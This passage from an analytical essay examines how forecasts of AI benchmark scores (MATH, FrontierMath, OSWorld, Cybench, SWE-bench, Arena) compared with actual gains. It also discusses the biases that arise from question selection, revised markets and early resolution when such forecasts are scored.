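Forecasts were most clearly too low on tests where models still did poorly. The table shows five one-year forecasts in logits, using the records after o3 for the 2025 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Gain forecast, in logits | Actual gain, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, to June 2022 | 7% | 0.67 | 2.61 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 24% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
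| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 71.7% | 1.06 | 0.51 |

Forecasters underestimated scores on four of the five tests, though only barely on FrontierMath. They clearly overestimated the score on the fifth, which had the highest starting score. Developers had also worked on that test the most, and faulty tasks were most likely to slow progress there. Five cases can't establish a rule, but a forecaster has more reason to allow for a large upward surprise on a test that models have just begun to solve than on one where they already score above 70%.

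Forecasters also overreact to the latest jump in scores. The FrontierMath forecasts made after o3 were too high, and traders paid far too much for distant Arena thresholds early in 2026. The 2025 contract on an Arena score of 1,500 also resolved to No, although weeks earlier the record had been close enough to make Yes look plausible.

Counting the misses overstates the tendency of forecasts to be too low. The 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament both asked about MATH and MMLU, so several of the underestimates came from the scores of the same few models. In the 2025 survey, four of the five medians were too low. If each median were independently and equally likely to be too low or too high, at least four of the five would miss on the same side 37.5% of the time.

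The choice of questions adds to this bias. Organisers prefer hard new tests with plenty of room to improve, where a breakthrough can leave forecasts far too low. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that platforms' questions often cover topics that competitive forecasters find interesting. AI Digest's survey focused on skills that matter for AI research, which AI companies work hard to improve. Few people return to tests where progress was slow, such as the one on altered images in the 2021 contest.

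Question writers also adjust their questions after surprising results. Manifold's 2025 FrontierMath market replaced an earlier one because AI had "already exceeded expectations" and the old score ranges were too low. The earlier forecasts look like underestimates, but the new market is more likely to produce overestimates because it starts from higher scores. A review of only one of these markets would therefore probably find only one kind of error.

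Scoring forecasts before the deadline has a similar effect, because a threshold question can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten thresholds a 50% chance of being passed within the year, and models pass three by June. All three resolved questions are Yes, so the forecaster looks too cautious, even though the forecasts may be accurate.

The same problem affects Wu and colleagues' finding that AI models predict that advances will come later than they do. Their questions about dates cover only advances that happened by March 2026, which leaves out every advance that took longer. A forecaster whose dates were right on average for all proposed advances would therefore still give dates that were too late on average for this set.

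The 2026 record so far has this flaw too. The ECI forecast of 169 and LEAP's forecasts for METR's time horizon are already too low or nearly so, but no forecast for the end of 2026 can be shown to be too high until the year is over. AI Digest closed its 2026 survey on 25 January, and its questions resolve after 31 December, when forecasters can count misses in both directions.
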